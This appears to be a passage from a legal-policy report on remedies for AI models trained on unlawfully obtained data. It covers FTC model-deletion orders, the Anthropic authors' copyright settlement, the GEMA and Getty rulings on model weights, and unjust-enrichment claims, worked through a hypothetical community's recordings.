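Clarifai had the photographs for over eleven and a half years. It has sold face recognition that can estimate age, race and gender, has worked for the US military and has raised money from Nvidia. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the photographs contributed to this. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

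The date of deletion matters because the company loses only what the model would have earned afterward. Suppose a face recognition model earns $1 million a year for five years, until a better one replaces it. The company loses $3 million if it has to delete the model after two years, but nothing if it has to delete it after eleven. Face recognition has improved so much since 2014 that Clarifai's earliest models were probably worth little by 2026, though a recent model trained on the same photographs could still have been valuable.

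#### What the people in the photographs received

The people in the photos received no money or notice under the settlement, and OkCupid does not have to tell anyone whether their face was among the three million.

Some users had tried to sue. *Class Action Claims Clarifai Harvested, Built Database of OKCupid Users' Profile Pictures* describes a proposed class action that accused Clarifai of breaking an Illinois law that requires companies to make disclosures before they collect biometric identifiers such as face scans. Most states have no comparable law that individuals can enforce.

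People whose faces were in Clearview AI's database came closer to receiving a share of the proceeds. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 it agreed to give members of a US class action a stake in the company. According to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026), a federal appeals court undid the settlement in 2026 because the nationwide class and the groups with claims under particular state laws had not had separate representatives. A settlement for the coastal people might face a similar objection if one lawyer negotiated for both the whole community and the families who own the restricted chants.

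### Why deletion can be out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule. Under it, a company must destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful, regardless of how much the data contributed or whether the company knew. Disgorgement normally takes only the gain linked to the wrong. He accepts that the early orders were probably fair, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised tools that depended heavily on the disputed data, but he is concerned about applying the rule to very large models.

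In a hypothetical case, two developers take the same 200 hours of recordings from a community without consent. One trains a voice generator on those recordings alone. The other combines them with 99,800 hours of lawfully obtained recordings to train a general speech recogniser.

| | Voice generator | Speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Hours taken without consent | 200 | 200 |
| Total training hours | 200 | 100,000 |
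| Tainted share | 100% | 0.2% |
| Value of the model | $1 million | $500 million |
| Gain from the recordings, by share of hours | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss if the developer must delete the model | $1 million | $500 million |

Both developers commit the same wrong and gain the same amount from it, but the second loses 500 times as much. If a model's value were spread evenly over its training data, a developer's loss would always equal its gain divided by the share of the data used without consent.

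Value is rarely spread so evenly. If the 200 hours are the recogniser's only source for the language, and customers who need that language account for 1% of its value, the gain is $5 million, and deletion costs 100 times that. The developer can also retrain without the recordings. If a training run costs $20 million and few customers leave in the meantime, the developer loses only about $20 million, 20 times the smaller estimate of the gain. That is still a severe penalty, but much less than the value of the model.

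The size of the loss also affects bargaining. Wilf-Townsend warns that the threat of deletion could turn small private claims into cases that put a whole company at risk. Communities might welcome that bargaining power, but if a developer had taken 0.2% of its training set from each of 500 groups without consent, any one of them could threaten the whole model, even after the developer had settled with the other 499.

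### Deterrence and narrower orders

The main argument for model deletion is that weaker remedies let companies profit from breaking the law. A company usually takes data to train on it, so deleting only the data after training lets the company keep the benefit. Courts also struggle to put a price on lost privacy, and deletion avoids the need for one.

Deterrence also depends on how often companies get caught. If one unlawful use in ten leads to an order, a company that gains $1 million from each use has to lose more than $10 million when caught, or taking the data is still profitable on average. By this reasoning, a $500 million loss is suitable for the same gain only if about one use in 500 leads to an order. Detection may be that rare for recordings scraped from small archives, because few developers publish what they used. But no one knows the rate, and a penalty based on a guess would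 fall entirely on the one company that was caught.

Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts apply the usual test for an injunction: whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be inadequate, how the hardships compare, and what the public interest requires. Courts should also consider how much the company knew and whether a narrower order would work. In the example, a court would probably order the voice generator deleted. It might let the developer keep the speech recogniser if the recordings had been collected by accident, but the developer's case would be weaker if it had ignored a notice on the archive's website.

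The FTC's orders include some narrower options. Ring did not have to delete where that was technically infeasible, and Amazon faced limits only on future training. A court could also set a deadline for retraining without the disputed data and let the developer run the old model until then. This would suit the speech recogniser better than immediate deletion, because people who rely on it, including speakers of other languages, could keep using it in the meantime.

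### Harm in making a model and harm in using it

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), Christina Lee argues that model deletion has become two remedies. One responds to harm done in making a model, such as collecting its training data unlawfully, and aims to stop the wrongdoer from profiting. The other responds to harm caused by using a model, even if it was trained lawfully, and works more like a product recall.

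The harm in Rite Aid's case came from the use of its face recognition system, which wrongly flagged customers as criminals. The FTC ordered the deletion of models derived from images the chain had collected. But another company had supplied the system, so the model that misidentified people might not have been deleted.

Lee also objects that deletion can miss the company at fault and burden innocent ones, because different companies often supply the data, train the model and run the product. In the OkCupid case, the company that broke its promise had no model to delete. Clarifai lost whatever the models were still worth, although the FTC had not accused it of anything. However, Clarifai is not the best example of an innocent party, since its chief executive had asked for the photographs.

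The coastal people could have both kinds of complaint. A deletion order would address the elders' objection to how a developer made its model, but the families who own the restricted chants would need an order that covers what models produce.

### Whether a community could obtain an order

A community can complain to the FTC, but the agency decides whether to act, and private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law and considers a case in the public interest. The commissioners who decide this are political appointees, and their priorities change. In 2021 Chopra called the Everalbum order a course correction, but in 2026 the two commissioners who voted on the OkCupid case approved a settlement with no deletion clause.

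Most of these cases also began with a broken promise or with rules protecting children. If a language app promised learners that it would not train on their recordings and then did so, the case would look much like Everalbum's. But the scraper that copied the coastal archive made no promise to the elders. The FTC could still argue that the copying was unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Loss of control over a people's stories is hard to fit into that test. Even if the FTC took the case, it would negotiate any settlement itself, and the community's council would have no right to approve it.

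Other claimants have begun to ask for model deletion. Texas sought it in a case against Meta under the state's biometric privacy law. Copyright holders can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawful copies and the equipment used to make them. Some argue that this equipment includes models, but the remedy helps only those who own the rights in the recordings.

These orders largely don't reach published weights. An order binds the company and anyone who acts together with it and knows of the order, so it usually doesn't bind someone who has already downloaded the model. Cambridge Analytica had to list everyone with whom it had shared data, but the developer of an open-weight model often has no list of who downloaded it.

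Publishing a model's weights also makes deletion orders a weaker deterrent. A developer that expects an order can release the weights before complying and may later benefit from improved versions that other people build. A court could forbid it to use those versions, as the FTC forbade Cambridge Analytica to receive "any benefit" from the Facebook data, but someone would have to detect any violation.

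## Copyright claims: the authors' settlement with Anthropic and rulings on model weights

The Federal Trade Commission chooses its own cases, but copyright owners can sue a developer themselves. The largest result so far is a settlement that requires Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion and destroy pirated books. Its models stay in use. Judges in Munich and London have since disagreed about whether a model's weights can be an unlawful copy. These cases help only copyright owners, and communities rarely own the copyright in their old songs and stories.

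### The 2025 ruling on training and piracy

In 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. They accused it of downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. To decide whether copying qualifies, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

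In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but refused to excuse the pirated copies, according to the website Record of Record. Anthropic therefore faced a trial over how it had obtained those copies, regardless of how it later used them.

The ruling would be of limited use to the invented coastal people. The company in that example copied their recordings from a public website where volunteers had posted them, and a US court might well treat that as lawful access.

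Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. US copyright law allows damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of loss. For the 482,460 books in the case, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. The parties settled in August 2025.

### Who qualified, and on what proof

The settlement covers people who owned the right to copy a book that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out three further conditions:

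- The book had an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication.

The lawyers used these records to list the works. Authors only had to find their title on the list and show who held the rights. As with the Benin Bronzes, one event (here, the downloads) served as proof for hundreds of thousands of items. The catalogue details that came with the pirate sites' files helped, and scraped recordings usually lack such details.

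The settlement administrator found copyright owners through the Copyright Office, ISBN databases, writers' organisations and more than 170 publishers, and sent notices to almost 595,000 people and companies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026, whereas average participation in class actions is below 10% by some estimates.

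The same system missed people not listed in the registers. Eight Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to expand the class. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the most substantial objections came from outside the class, and that the court refused to consider them because the objectors had no standing. People outside the class keep the right to bring their own cases, but would have to pay for them.

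Language was also an obstacle. Esquivel, a writer in Mexico, learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline. She said she could not understand the notice and that nobody had provided a Spanish translation. The judge let her opt out late, partly because she had since had a stroke. People who speak a small language and have no publisher would be even less likely to hear about a settlement in time.

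### What Anthropic paid, destroyed and kept

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The only timely appeals concerned lawyers' fees, which she had cut from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. Owners claimed 449,731 works, and the first payment was $2,203.56 per work, according to Bartz v. Anthropic class counsel's *Status Report* (2026). The administrator planned to send it in the week of 23 November, and Faisal reports that authors received money that week.

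Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the last $450 million of the settlement, plus interest, due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). After the remaining fees, this payment should add about $930 per work, for a total of roughly $3,100. An author often shares this with a publisher, and a court-appointed official settles disputes over the split.

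Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two sites and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. In return, the owners gave up claims over its past acquisition and copying of the listed books. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the owners keep any claims over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

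The settlement's terms don't cover the models. One objector asked the court to order their deletion, and others wanted a licensing scheme or credit for sources in Claude's answers. The judge said these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it has sold, although news reports such as Fortune (2026) describe the money as payment for training Claude on pirated books. If Anthropic's statement is right, deleting Claude would have made little sense as a remedy. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released.

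### GEMA v. OpenAI: lyrics stored in the weights

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over nine German song lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, but they disagreed about whether the models contained copies of them.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that song lyrics were fixed in the weights of OpenAI's models, which is enough for a copy under EU law. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics when users simply asked for the words or the chorus of a song, and the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be coincidence. The judges also relied on computer science research showing that models can memorise training data. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that they rejected OpenAI's argument that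 GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that held each lyric. Their reasoning is also a sensible answer to the Hamburg data protection commissioner's argument that weights hold only fragments.

The court also decided that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them, did not cover memorised lyrics. It largely granted GEMA's demands for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters (PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025)). The ruling is therefore unlikely to be of much help to a people that objects to false accounts of itself.

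If the ruling stands, blocking the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers would probably not be enough, because the copy in the weights would itself be an infringement. OpenAI could remove the lyrics from the model or buy a licence, which is what GEMA wants. The case is on appeal at Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

GEMA won again in the lower court on 31 July 2026, against the AI music company Suno. The judges barred Suno from copying six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", or training on them without consent, and ordered it to disclose the related profits. That ruling isn't final either (laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026)).

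The EU's highest court may settle the question for all member states in a Hungarian case about Google's chatbot Gemini. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*), but this opinion doesn't bind the judges.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI: weights that hold no photographs

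A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had accused the developer, Stability AI, of training the model on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that importing the model weights was unlawful because Stability would have infringed its copyright by making them in Britain.

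Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights counts as one (Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she found that training had changed Stable Diffusion's weights without ever storing the photographs in them, and in her view something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy.

The two rulings differ partly because GEMA could show that the model output whole lyrics, while Getty's case depended on how Stability had made the weights. A restricted chant that a voice generator sings almost note for note is like the lyrics in GEMA's case. The elders' accent, which the model learned from all their recordings without storing any of them, is like Getty's photographs, and neither court's reasoning would protect it.

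According to Tobitt (2025), Getty has permission to appeal and argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. The appeal came before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, companies that knowingly import such a model into Britain could also be liable, which could have large consequences for open weights. The appeal won't settle whether training in Britain is lawful, since the High Court never decided that.

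### Why US courts have been slow to order changes to models

No court is known to have ordered a developer to retrain or destroy a model, or make it unlearn material, because of copyright infringement. The Munich injunctions come closest, but they don't prescribe a method. In the United States, the clearest explanation for this is Judge Eumi Lee's ruling of 25 March 2025, which denied Concord and other music publishers an injunction against Anthropic.

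The publishers asked for relatively little. They wanted Anthropic to stop using their lyrics in future training, and they did not ask it to retrain or withdraw existing models. The lawyer Su Li, in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, describes three reasons for the refusal:

- **Unclear scope.** The publishers did not specify how many songs the order would cover, and gave Anthropic no definite way to check whether it was complying.
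- **Weak evidence of irreparable harm.** The harm to the publishers' reputation seemed to come from Claude's answers, not from training. They also had not shown that training reduced their licence fees from lyrics websites, which do not compete with Claude.
- **Money as an alternative.** Even if the publishers had lost income, they had not shown that damages could not make up for it.

The coastal people could answer the first objection with a list of their recordings. They would have a better argument on the third, since no payment makes up for outsiders hearing a chant that only certain families may hear. But that harm also comes from the model's output. *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Li and Lee, 2026) suggests that judges may also be cautious about slowing down AI development.

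### Whether changing the outputs later cures the copying

The publishers and Anthropic had already settled the part of the request that concerned Claude's answers. That agreement probably weakened the rest of the request, because it dealt with the harm that was easiest to show. Output controls can therefore help a developer in court even when they don't change the weights.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that measures taken after training, such as unlearning, cannot remove liability. They assume, for the sake of argument, that unlearning works perfectly, so that the model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the disputed works. Even then, they argue, the developer infringed copyright when it saved the files and again when it loaded them into memory for training. On this view, unlearning may reduce the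 penalty but does not undo the infringement.

They add that the weights may remain an unlawful copy even after the developer has blocked an output. US law defines a copy as something fixed in a stable form that people can perceive, directly or with a machine. A file of weights is stable, and a skilled attacker may still be able to extract the work from it.

The argument about timing is sound, but it depends on the original copying being unlawful. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which Alsup rejected for lawfully acquired books. The argument about weights applies only to works that someone can extract, so it does not cover a work's diffuse influence on a model. Liability for a past act also does not determine the remedy. Anthropic's payment for the pirated books did not affect its models.

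Utsunomiya and colleagues want remedies to apply to the model itself in some cases, as the Federal Trade Commission's order against Everalbum did. They also recommend that developers save the weights often enough during training to be able to repeat it without disputed material.

### Unjust enrichment, with a worked example

Li and Lee propose a claim based on the developer's gain instead of the owner's loss. Unjust enrichment is an old doctrine of common law, the legal tradition of England and many of its former colonies, under which people must give back benefits that it would be unjust to keep. A court asks four questions:

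1. Did the developer gain something, such as money or a better model?
2. Did it gain at the claimant's expense?
3. Was the gain unjust, for example because the claimant never consented?
4. Does the developer have a defence, such as a contract or a legal exception?

The developer's gain is difficult to quantify. Li and Lee cite two measures from the legal scholar Peter Birks: an expense the developer would inevitably have had to pay, and a benefit it has turned into money. Utsunomiya and colleagues add what the developer earned by reaching the market sooner.

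Suppose a developer trained a paid transcription service on the coastal people's 120 hours of recordings. Recording and transcribing 120 hours with permission would have cost $500 an hour and taken a year. The service has made $30 million in profit over three years, including $5,000 a month from customers who need the coastal language.

| Measure of the gain | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
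| Expense saved | 120 × $500 | $60,000 |
| Expense saved and a year's head start | $60,000 + 12 × $5,000 | $120,000 |
| Profit from the language, half of it due to the archive | 36 × $5,000 × 0.5 | $90,000 |
| Total profit, by the archive's share of hours | $30 million × 0.12% | $36,000 |

The largest figure is more than three times the smallest, and the half in the third row is a guess. The developer could also argue that the expense was never inevitable, because it would otherwise have left the language out. If it had given the model away, as OpenAI did with Whisper's weights, it might have made little money from it. Li and Lee accept that attributing gains to a particular dataset is extremely difficult and call for more research. The Cali Fund avoids this problem by charging companies without tracing what they used.

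All four amounts are small compared with what registration can be worth. If a court counted each of the archive's 1,000 online recordings as a separate work, they would bring in about $3 million at the Anthropic settlement's rate of about $3,000 per work.

US judges often dismiss unjust enrichment claims over unauthorised copying because copyright law already covers it. Li and Lee report a similar result in a New York case about cloned voices, where the judge dismissed two voice actors' unjust enrichment claim because the state's publicity law covered it, though their claim under that law survived. English law is more flexible and allows recovery for unjust enrichment alongside a copyright claim.

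Li and Lee count it as an advantage of the doctrine that owners needn't prove the developer acted wrongfully, but this is only partly true, because fair use could still be a defence. They also write that a claimant must show protected ownership, which most communities lack.

### Why traditional material mostly falls outside copyright

Copyright protects original works by identifiable authors for a limited time, usually the author's life plus 50 or 70 years. The restricted chants have no known composer and are centuries old, so anyone may copy their words and melodies. In the United States, a story has no federal copyright until someone fixes it, for example by writing it down or recording it. Copyright never protects style, knowledge or language.

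Recordings have a separate copyright, which usually belongs to whoever arranged them, as Fewkes did with the Passamaquoddy cylinders. Under typical rules, the coastal archive would divide as follows:

| Item | Words and music | Sound recording |
|---|---|---|
| Chant by an unknown composer | Nobody | Whoever arranged the recording |
| Old story in an elder's own words | Perhaps the elder, for her wording only | Whoever arranged the recording |
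| Song that an elder wrote in 1990 | The elder, then her heirs | Whoever arranged the recording |
| Volunteer's recording of conversations | Perhaps each speaker | The volunteer or the archive |

Performers have rights of their own in many countries. The 1996 WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty requires its members to give singers, including those who perform folklore, control over the copying of their recorded performances for at least 50 years. An elder who sang a chant in 1995 might have a claim even though nobody owns the copyright in the chant. But the right belongs to her, not to the community, and she may have signed it away.

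Courts have been reluctant to recognise a community as the owner of copyright. In 1998 an Australian federal court considered a fabric that copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist. The court held that he alone owned the copyright, but that he had a duty to protect his people's interests in the sacred knowledge the painting contained. If he had failed to act against the copier, the court might have let his people do so.

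The registration requirement rules out still more claims. A foreign copyright owner can sue in the United States without registering, but generally cannot claim the fixed damages that made the Anthropic settlement so large. If a linguist had published the coastal people's stories in a registered book, and Anthropic had downloaded it, the $3,000 would have gone to the linguist and the publisher. The storytellers would have received nothing unless a contract gave them a share.

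Contract law may be more useful than copyright. Utsunomiya and colleagues point to a 1996 US case in which a court enforced a consumer-only licence against a man who resold telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. An archive could make visitors accept a ban on AI training before they listen, and then sue a company that broke it, even over a centuries-old chant. Terms at the foot of a web page are much weaker, since a company can say it never agreed to them. Like the kaitiakitanga licence, the ban would not bind anyone who got the files from somebody else.
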